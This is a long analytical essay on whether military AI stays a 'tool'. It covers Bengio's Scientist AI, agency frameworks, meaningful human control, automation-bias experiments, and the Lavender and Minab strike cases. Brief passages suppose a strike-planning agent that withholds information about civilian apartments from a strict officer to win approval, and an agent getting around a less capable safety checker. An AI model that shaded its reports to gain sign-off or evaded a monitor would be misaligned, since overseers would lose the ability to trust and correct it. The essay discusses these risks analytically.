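The first component is a world model, which generates theories of cause and effect to explain the data. It keeps many theories at once and weights each by its simplicity and how well it explains the data. The weight for simplicity falls exponentially with the theory's length, so in the usual version a theory that takes ten more bits to write down starts out about a thousand times less likely. The second component, the inference machine, receives a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories, without recommending anything.

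An officer with the list of a hundred targets could ask how likely it is that a truck beside a school carries missiles, and how likely a strike is to kill civilians. Suppose two theories explain the images equally well. In the first, the truck belongs to the army and the school is empty, and the chance of killing civilians is 5 per cent. In the second, the truck is delivering food to the school, and the chance is 85 per cent. The inference machine would average the two and answer 45 per cent. Ordinary training does not penalise a neural network for settling on one explanation when several fit the data, so a network could settle on the army truck and report 5 per cent.

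Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the danger they fear, so removing one would prevent most routes to a loss of human control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has very few affordances and, if the design works, has no goals. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome in the world to another, other things being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Scientist AI should have no such preferences, because each question has a single correct probability given the world model, and a fully trained system would have no room to choose an answer for its effect. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next. If a forecast might change the event it predicts, people can ask about an imagined world in which the system does not exist.

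On this definition, even a classifier can have a preference. One trained only to give the true label a high probability has none, but Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier has one if its designers give one class twice the weight of another. Armies have a reason to do this, since a missed launcher can kill their own soldiers. If designers count launchers double in training, the classifier will learn to report an object that has a 40 per cent chance of being a launcher as 57 per cent likely to be one, since (2 × 0.4) ÷ (2 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.57. This is a very small amount of goal-directedness, and the goal came from people, but an officer who sees 57 per cent cannot tell that the figure already includes a judgment about which mistakes matter more. It would be better to train the classifier for accuracy alone and let the commander decide what probability is high enough to act on.

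Scientist AI is a research plan. In 2025 its proposers acknowledged that researchers had used the methods behind its world model only on theories that covered particular domains and were short enough for fairly small networks to generate. Its strongest safety guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit, and a real system would only approximate the correct probabilities.

Such a system may be useful sooner as a check on agents. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. They add that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find a way around it. In the example of the two plans, the checker could alert the officer to the apartments even if the planner's summary omitted them.

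### Three accounts of agency applied to the grid

The no-agency reading depends on what agency means. Bengio and colleagues treat goals as decisive, but others who study AI agents or want to limit them measure different things.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the ability to affect the environment. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, through breaking a goal into subgoals and balancing them, to generating new goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. They do not say at which level a system stops being a tool, because they want to help regulators fit the rules to the kind of agent.

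Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scores give a rough measure of the effect of human approval. In what they call a mediated environment, a system can affect the world only through people who interpret its output, decide or act. In a physical environment, it acts directly. A system with limited influence scores 2 in a mediated environment and 3 in a physical one, one with intermediate influence scores 3 and 4, and one with comprehensive influence scores 4 and 5. Routing the output through a person therefore lowers efficacy by one level and does not change goal complexity. They present the scores as rules of thumb, so the exact size of the difference means little. But a powerful planning system that acts through an officer can have the same efficacy score as a less powerful machine that acts alone.

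In the *Executive summary* (2025) of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the head of the Future of Life Institute, describes AI systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he counts other systems as tools as long as people can control them. His examples with only one of the properties are an auction-bidding bot (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and the Go program AlphaGo (intelligence). Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and need much more management.

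None of these writers rates the four cases from the grid, but their definitions can be applied to them.

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that lists targets for sign-off | No goals if trained only for accuracy | Autonomy 1, efficacy 2, goal complexity 0, generality 1 | Tool: capable but narrow |
| Language-model agent that plans strikes for sign-off | Agent with restricted affordances | Autonomy 3, efficacy 3, goal complexity 4, generality 3 | Tool needing close management: general and capable |
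| Harpy | Very little intelligence, so very little agency | Autonomy unclear, efficacy 3, goal complexity 1, generality 1 | Tool: autonomous only |
| System that plans and fires, such as Fury | Narrow agent | Autonomy 4, efficacy 4, goal complexity 4, generality 2 | Tool only if controllable: autonomous and fairly capable |

Other people might score some cells a level higher or lower. The Harpy's autonomy is the hardest to score. It can do only one automated task, which suggests level 1, but nobody oversees it after launch, which suggests level 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from one for self-driving cars, which usually need less supervision as they do more of the driving, but weapons often don't follow that pattern.

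The system that plans and fires has the same profile that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car. The planning agent has the profile they give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to other software. If the planning agent can order new drone passes without human approval, its environment is no longer fully mediated, and its efficacy should be somewhat higher. Asking only whether a person approves the strike would miss this change.

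All three accounts treat the classifier as a tool or something close to one, but they disagree about the planning agent, the case that matters most for the tool principle. Bengio and colleagues consider it an agent, and the officer only limits what it can do. Aguirre would count it as a tool if people kept it under strict control. So someone can want AI to remain a tool, and worry a great deal about powerful agents, without holding the pure no-agency reading.

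Aguirre's idea of control requires people to be "deeply and centrally involved" in what a system does and to keep its key decisions for themselves. If a system acts autonomously, someone must guarantee limits on its actions by giving the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that number. The maker of the Harpy might have to state how likely it is to attack something other than an enemy radar. Aguirre also says that software is likely to make some decisions, including life-and-death ones, in ways that violate moral or legal principles. His account therefore includes much of the approval reading, and the Harpy passes his test for powerful AI much more easily than his test for control.

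### Whether agency is in the machine or in the observer

One objection is that "agent" describes how people think about a machine, not the machine itself. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* asks how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs, at the level of the machine, from an agent programmed with the same goal. Karnofsky himself granted that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps, or to any set of actions. By the same reasoning, one could say that the Harpy wants to destroy radars and that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees.

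The objection is right that goals are easy to attribute if any regular behaviour counts as having one. But attributing a goal is more useful for some systems than others. Saying that the Harpy wants to destroy radars adds nothing to the rule that it dives on a certain kind of signal. By contrast, saying that the planning agent is trying to get transport aircraft safely across the coast lets us predict that it will rebuild the timetable when a refuelling aircraft drops out, even if nobody has written a rule for that. Describing the agent this way doesn't require a view about machine minds, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their account doesn't require agents to have human-like mental states.

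Whatever we call the software, engineers can also test it directly for the worrying kind of planning. They could run it twice on identical battlefield data, once with a strict officer's approval record and once with a lenient officer's. Different plans might only mean that the software is following the strict officer's standards. But if it describes the same plan to both officers and tells the strict one less about the apartments, the summaries have become a means of getting approval.

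### Tools that become agents when someone connects them

Suppose an army accepts a classifier because it has no goals, and a programmer then writes a script around it. Whenever the classifier detects a launcher with 60 per cent confidence, the script sends a drone for a closer look, runs the classifier again, and requests a strike if the confidence has risen to 90 per cent. The classifier is unchanged, but the whole system now gathers evidence and acts on it to pursue a fixed aim. If a language model replaced the script, the system might pursue quite general aims.

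Bengio and colleagues accept that their own design has this weakness, since someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out each answer, and feed the results back in. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous requests, and say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly say that adding memory, reasoning or access to other software can change an agent's profile while the underlying model stays the same. They favour reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people use them.

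People have strong incentives to make these connections. Karnofsky thought that most software naturally makes suggestions, but Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without asking. Computers reallocate their memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without requesting permission, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. The essayist Gwern Branwen has since argued that agents will tend to outperform tools, which makes a ban on agents hard to sustain.

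The best reply is to apply the no-agency reading to the whole system rather than its parts. If an officer asks the classifier 30 questions and works out a plan from the answers, the officer does the planning. But if a program does the same, the program and classifier together are an agent, even though the classifier still has no goals. This position is reasonable, but it weakens part of the no-agency reading's appeal, which was that it concerned the software itself, whereas approval depends on how people use it. If a short script can turn a tool into an agent, both readings depend on the arrangement around the software, and inspectors would have to examine every connection in a headquarters where programmers change them all the time.

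### Killing without agency

People can still use a system without agency to kill many others. Maven probably had little agency when American forces used it to help find thousands of targets in Iran. Bostrom notes that an oracle gives only limited protection against foolish use by its operator, and could give that operator enormous power. Bengio and colleagues warn that people could use even a goalless AI to design biological weapons. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw, which can cut off a leg but doesn't decide to, and uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger.

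People who hold the no-agency reading can accept all this, because they worry about software that pursues something its users did not want. They can add that people remain responsible for what they do with a chainsaw. That is a good answer to the worry that humans will lose control of AI, but a much weaker one for people living near a target. Those people have as much to fear from a commander's bad orders, or from a classifier that mistakes a school bus for a launcher, as from an agent with a misguided plan. If a commander orders strikes on every vehicle that the classifier rates as more than 50 per cent likely to be a launcher, and its ratings are accurate, up to half of the vehicles just above that line will be something else, and testing the software for goals would not reveal the problem.

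## The case that what counts is informed human judgment, wherever it is exercised

An officer who signs off on a strike against every vehicle that a classifier rates above 50 per cent satisfies both readings of the tool principle, since a person approves each strike and the software has no goals. The strikes may still be reckless. On a third view, what matters is whether somebody understood the weapon and the situation well enough to make a real decision about that use of force. This judgment can be made early or late, and well or badly at any stage. A commander can exercise it by choosing where and for how long a weapon may search, an officer by approving or refusing a target, and an operator by watching a weapon in flight and calling it off.

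This standard is usually called meaningful human control, which means, roughly, that people have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons.

Supporters of the standard are dissatisfied with talk of the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, points out in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that whether a person is in the loop depends on how the loop is drawn. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but only on it if it covers just speed and distance. The crew that launches a Harpy is in the loop for the launch and out of it for the choice of radar. DiNapoli adds that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum for how good the person's involvement must be. Bode warns in *Human-Machine Interaction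 and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) that a human at the end of the process may be "ornamental", and that focusing on this last step distracts people from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed account of the standard. It starts from a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who knows he should go outside to rescue someone, but can't, fails the first requirement, and someone who acts after brainwashing fails the second. The paper applies both requirements to people and machines together, so the process includes the weapon, its software, its crew and the staff who plan its use.

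Their tracking condition requires the whole process to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. It must also be a process that would have responded if the facts had been different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow, because most of the wolves had snow behind them. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

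The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly blame them for those effects. This understanding can come well before the harm. Drunk drivers may be in no state to decide anything when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink.

Suppose software labels a truck beside a school as a missile launcher, and an officer approves a strike on it. To check tracking, we can ask what would have happened if the truck had been delivering food. An officer who had the original images and time to look at them might well have refused. One who saw only a label and coordinates would have approved the strike anyway, so the process doesn't track the most important fact, whether the truck is a missile launcher, even though the officer had the power to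 refuse.

The strike can also fail on tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the programmers know a machine's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine, so nobody both understands the machine and takes responsibility for it. An officer's signature on the strike wouldn't fill this gap, because it would identify who approved the strike without showing that the officer knew how often the software mistakes trucks for launchers.

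Suppose a crew launches a Harpy over a stretch of open sea where, according to good intelligence, only enemy warships use radars of the kind it seeks. The munition itself responds to little besides the radar signal, and would dive on the same radar if someone had mounted it on a hospital roof. But the process includes the people who chose the place and the hour, and they would not have launched if they had expected a hospital ship there. If little can change between launch and strike, and the crew understands how the Harpy works, the attack plausibly meets both conditions. The same launch over a city would not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly point out that if a driverless car can't deal safely with cyclists, engineers can build separate lanes so that it never meets one.

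They are more cautious about weapons than this example may suggest. They think current robots that could start attacks unsupervised in a disorderly environment would not be under meaningful human control. The scholar Roorda had argued that commanders keep sufficient control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require someone to be present at the moment of attack, but doubt that following a procedure guarantees understanding. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before deployment, including the likely presence of civilians, the chance that the enemy could tamper with the software, and whether staff could switch the weapon off in time.

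Their account also allows a war crime to be under meaningful human control. If a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the weapon is doing what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. This seems right to me as a description of control, but it means the standard can only be a minimum.

### Five levels of supervision

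Noel Sharkey, who chaired a group of scientists campaigning for robot arms control, explains his five levels of human supervision of weapons in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018).

| Level | What happens | Sharkey's verdict | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | In the loop |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | In the loop |
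| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | In the loop |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | On the loop |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Out of the loop |

A rule that requires approval before release permits the first three levels. Sharkey rejects level 3 because people reason quickly and automatically unless they have the time and attention to deliberate, and quick reasoning ignores what isn't in view. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for an enemy fighter, when a look around would have shown that the man was shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. Sharkey cites an experiment with software for directing Tomahawk missiles in which people who only had to approve the computer's choice did markedly worse when that choice was wrong. He also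 worries about level 2, particularly when the list is ranked, because a hurried person will tend to accept the top option.

The officer with the hundred targets could be at any of the first three levels. At level 1, the officer would study and judge the evidence on each launcher before deciding on an attack. At level 2, the officer would pick some launchers from the list. At level 3, the officer would click through the software's choices one at a time, and the log might show the same hundred decisions.

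An article published in 2026 on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, presents a scenario in which a commander has 90 seconds to decide on a strike. At 2.47 in the morning, an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has never met the analysts behind it, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The strike goes well, but the commander has had to invent a procedure on the spot, and the author thinks the good outcome was luck.

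Sharkey's own conditions for meaningful control include full awareness of the target area at the time of a specific attack and a way to call the attack off quickly. They would rule out the Harpy even over the empty sea. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) apply a slightly modified version of his levels more flexibly, proposing that the legally required level depend on matters such as where a weapon operates and how it performs its tasks. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* they propose a high level of control as the default, with exceptions only where states have agreed on them internationally. That could allow a ship's missile defences without letting each navy write its own exception.

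### Control without anyone present

Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology goes much further, arguing in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) that people can meaningfully control a weapon that selects and attacks targets after they release it. He borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which a machine carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them, and holds that a person needs to be in the policy loop.

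People can limit a weapon in several ways. Some limits come from the hardware, since a munition with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away. Others are set for the operation, such as the area, the hour and the time after which the weapon switches itself off. Within those limits, people choose what counts as a target, which sensors must agree, how confident the software must be and which markings show that something must never be attacked. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but can't tell them from bulldozers. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are asleep and tanks are still in the field.

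Limits on a weapon's search area and time can greatly reduce mistakes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that in a given district a civilian machine that the weapon would mistake for a tank appears, on average, once per 1,000 square kilometres per hour. A weapon that searches 20 square kilometres for one hour should meet 0.02 of them, or about one in every 50 launches. A weapon that searches 200 square kilometres for a day should meet 4.8. The tighter limits cut the expected number of mistakes by a factor of 240, even though no one approves individual targets.

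Wood also argues from consistency that if control had to cover each attack as it happens, ships' missile defences would be impermissible, and older weapons that scatter several warheads over an area might be too. He calls this version of the standard a ban in disguise. He also objects to the tracking condition, using the example of a thermostat. If a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to his office, he has a moral reason to turn up the heating. The thermostat doesn't respond to that reason, yet it is under his control, and if he forgets to adjust it the fault is his.

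I think the thermostat example is a weaker objection than Wood supposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the whole process, which includes Wood, to respond to reasons, but they don't require the machine to understand them. Wood's example does show that a process can fail because a person was careless, and in that case it is odd to say that nobody was in control. Wood and his opponents could agree about what went wrong in most real cases and still disagree about whether to call it a loss of control.

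Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if it carries out what a competent person has already decided, and a system "will-offloading" if it leads people to hand their decisions over to it. His main example of will-offloading is decision-support software. The person who launches the anti-tank weapon has had to think about the area, the bystanders and the weapon's faults. But the person who receives a recommendation starts from the machine's answer, may trust it more than their own judgment, and can end up merely pressing buttons. So, contrary to the approval reading, an officer who approves every strike may have less control than a commander who approves none of them individually.

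Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent this, so his criticism doesn't apply to all decision-support software. The contrast he draws is also less clear than he suggests, because a commander could ask a planning agent to suggest the search area, the hour and the confidence threshold, then accept its suggestions in a hurry. Launching an autonomous weapon would then involve as much offloading as any approved strike. Wood's defence also assumes that people act in good faith and know their weapons well, and he excludes weapons that go on learning after launch. He says he is not making a positive case for autonomous weapons.

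### What nobody can judge in advance

The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), gives the most serious reply to this kind of argument. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. Following these rules takes judgments about particular things at particular times. But people who activate an autonomous weapon don't know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. They must judge in advance that every strike it could make, throughout the area and period in which it operates, would be lawful.

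This is sometimes impossible because the facts that make a target lawful can change. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while it carries them. A soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and someone laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like someone about to shoulder one. A target's value can also change, which matters because the law compares civilian harm with the military advantage expected from the attack.

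The same problem affects the arithmetic about bulldozers. The rate of one per 1,000 square kilometres per hour is an estimate made before the launch. If the fighting drives families to flee at night on their tractors, the rate might be 50 times higher, and the weapon with the tight limits would then meet an average of one per launch. The commander's reasoning would have been sound at launch but out of date while the weapon was still in the air.

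Wood has a partial answer in another article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026). He argues that the law mainly regulates uses of weapons and doesn't demand certainty. Attackers may go ahead knowing that civilians will be harmed, as long as the target is military and the harm is minimised and proportionate. Grenades and artillery shells also land in places that may have changed while they were in the air. But a gun crew may be wrong about who is standing near the target it chose, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may be wrong about what the target is.

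The objection is therefore strong against weapons that attack people, or objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. It is much weaker against warships and military radars, which are military wherever they are. The Red Cross makes a similar distinction. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects users can't predict. It would restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, in situations without civilians, with limits on area and duration and with effective human supervision. The philosopher Zając considers keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians as one way to satisfy the rule on excessive harm. Wood and the Red Cross both think that limits set beforehand matter, but they disagree about whether commanders can be trusted to choose those limits and how often a person must still be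 watching.

### A different question about tools

On this view, whether a named person can explain a particular use of force and answer for it is a more useful question than whether the weapon is a tool. The second question is the wrong one to ask because its answer varies with how people use the weapon. *Human-controllable AI* states explicitly that an AI system stays a tool if it remains under effective human control.

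These answers match neither of the earlier readings. The Harpy passes because its crew could explain why they launched it over that stretch of sea, although nobody approved the particular radar. The simple classifier fails if the officer can say only that the label was red. The planning agent passes if the officer can explain why those five radars mattered and what the agent left out. That will be harder the more of the planning the agent did. Agency therefore still matters, because it can make a plan harder to understand. An army's use of the same software could also become unacceptable when the fighting speeds up, if officers have too little time to understand its output.

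An article on The Cove suggests questions a legal officer would ask to put informed judgment into practice. These are whether the evidence shows a lawful target independently of the AI, where the data came from, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. A commander who can't answer the first question probably shouldn't authorise the strike.

But an army could technically meet the standard by appointing someone to take the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible for what they couldn't know or prevent is unfair, and may also fail in court. The explanation has to exist before the strike, because almost anyone can come up with one afterwards.

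### Words that most states can accept

The standard's main weakness is that governments can endorse it and carry on as before. The article on The Cove compares the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" with similar wording from Britain ("appropriate human oversight") and NATO ("appropriate levels of judgment and care"). In September 2025, 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement. Australia was not among them, and its commanders may have to work to whatever standard an ally has built into the software.

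*Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, treats the "constructive ambiguity" of meaningful human control as an advantage because it can help states with different positions talk. But the term is ambiguous on the points in dispute. Roff and Moyes (2016) ask whether people are supposed to control the technology itself or the wider situation in which it is used. When the British government said its weapons would stay under human control, ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* noted that this could mean pressing a button to start an attack or merely programming a weapon for a mission.

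The language can also shift towards giving machines more freedom. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) reports growing agreement that people may exercise the necessary judgment before deployment, which leaves room for lethal autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) find even "control" too restrictive, and note that the UN's expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They propose "meaningful human command", modelled on the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. This arrangement is well tested with human subordinates, but with a machine it comes close to the Fury demonstration, in which someone entered an objective and the software did the rest.

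Two armies could accept the same standard while one has an officer study every target and the other sends out munitions with a search area and a time limit. Defenders of the standard can argue that any accurate wording has to be flexible, because the right kind of judgment differs between a ship under missile attack and a street full of people. That is a fair point, but flexible wording leaves each army to decide whether its own judgment was good enough.

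## Whether the person approving a strike changes the outcome

The approval reading relies on officers catching mistakes. If they approve almost everything the software recommends, every strike still depends on their consent, but roughly the same people die as would have died without their review. Two experiments and several real cases give some evidence of how often that review changes the outcome.

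### What a signature is worth

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets for an officer to approve, and 100 of them are wrong. The officer mistakenly refuses 5 per cent of the correct ones, perhaps because an image is blurred, which leaves 855 correct strikes out of a possible 900. The number of wrong strikes depends on how many of the 100 wrong targets the officer refuses.

| Share of errors the officer catches | Wrong strikes | Correct strikes | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
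|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

An officer who refuses 5 per cent of the wrong nominations and 5 per cent of the correct ones makes the list shorter but no more accurate. Let e be the share of nominations that are wrong, c the share of wrong nominations that the officer refuses, and r the share of correct nominations that the officer refuses. The share of approved strikes that are wrong is then e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)], which equals e when c equals r.

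Counting refusals therefore can't show whether the officer judges nominations well. The officer in the last row refuses 125 nominations, including 80 that are wrong. Someone who refused 125 at random would catch only 12 or 13 of the wrong nominations.

Careful review needs fewer people than one might expect. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each nomination would get through all 1,000 in 5.6 hours. At ten minutes each, the job would take 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, which is seven desks staffed around the clock for one day. A force that can strike as many targets in a day as the Americans did in Iran can surely staff seven desks. Ten minutes may still be too short for a difficult target, and some targets will have moved before the review ends.

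### Two experiments on taking a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to miss what the machine doesn't flag. It can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because a machine gave it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants used a short guide to aircraft features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, each with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they gave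 an answer, received a recommendation supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could then keep their answer or switch. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. Holding other characteristics constant, they estimated that people with the lowest scores switched after the AI's advice 20 per cent of the time, those with middling scores 25 per cent and those with the highest scores 16 per cent. People who got every practice round right also switched less often, 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right.

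These differences are modest, and the top of the scale includes only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions correctly. Switching also isn't always a mistake, because the AI was often right. A bigger problem is that most participants were bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, and guessing at random would give 2.5. The results mainly describe how people respond to advice they have little ability to check, while armies assume an approving officer can check it.

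Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, studied people more like that officer. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, and the comparison group got 52 per cent. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0 per cent of the time.

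Those figures make both groups look more resistant than they were, because the AI was wrong in only about half of the rounds. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Even these rates don't measure how many errors an officer would let through, because someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch and so isn't counted as having followed it.

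The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent), and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, since soldiers should trust a well-tested system more. But in the experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often as the other one, so an army can also get more agreement from its officers just by telling them that the software is thoroughly tested.

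According to the same paper, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion by far the more common fault. That figure is probably too high. The percentages are based on 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the "rejections" probably include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer.

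There are other reasons for caution. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, and the 236 who volunteered spent about 12 minutes on a survey with no lives at stake. The public had answered three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues also point out that they could measure only whether people acted on wrong advice, not whether they overlooked something the machine failed to mention.

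For strikes, whether the person or the machine answers first matters more than any of this. Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. An officer reviewing target nominations normally sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate opinion. The Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites, in which approvers did badly when the computer was wrong, is closer to the officer's situation.

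A separate opinion can be useful even when it isn't very accurate. Suppose an officer who is right 77 per cent of the time, like the average cadet in practice, judges all 1,000 nominations without seeing the software's answer and refuses wherever the two disagree. If the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the officer catches 77 of the 100 errors, and only 3.2 per cent of the approved strikes are wrong. But the officer also refuses 207 legitimate targets, which few commanders would tolerate for long. They could send the disagreements to a second reviewer instead.

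Better software may not improve strikes as much as its makers hope. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. People stop looking for mistakes that they almost never find. To take an extreme case, if a target list contains 100 errors and an officer catches 80 per cent of them, 20 get through. If better software cuts the errors fivefold, to 20, but the officer relaxes and catches only 10 per cent, 18 still get through.

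### Twenty seconds per name

Lavender is an Israeli program that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officials. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen each person. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army allowed this although it knew that the system made what officials regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

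The Israeli military says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The military's account is compatible with almost everything Abraham's sources described, because a person who glances at a name and approves it has made the decision.

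Based on later reporting in the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of operators deciding within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected how confident commanders required the system to be before they accepted a target. If they are right, the person who exercised judgment was whoever set that threshold, before any name appeared on a screen. The officer who approved a particular name would still have had little influence on whether it was the right one.

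The reported check was also poorly suited to catching the reported errors. The column in the *Inquirer* gives the examples of someone with the same name as a Hamas member and someone who had inherited a phone number. Most people mistaken for a man would also be men, so checking for a male voice or face would miss most of these errors. Spending ten minutes on the same check would not have helped, because the officer needed to find out who was using the phone.

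That would have been feasible to staff. Nover, citing the *Guardian*, reports that Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets. Reviewing them for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or 26 officers working eight hours a day for a month. If the 10 per cent figure held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT. The Associated Press (2026) found in July that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings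 of the Pentagon's inquiry, which were still unpublished in late October. Most of what follows therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

The accounts agree that old data was a main cause. In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report carried by KSL, two people briefed on the preliminary findings said US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The agency's records listed the building as part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. A legal analysis in Just Security also describes the preliminary finding as a targeting error that stemmed from the agency's outdated coding.

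The information needed to correct the record was available. Satellite images show that the site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a *Washington Post* analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An analyst questioned the site's classification as early as 2019, but the military kept revalidating it as a target, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) that cites public reporting. The Decoder, summarising an investigation in the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

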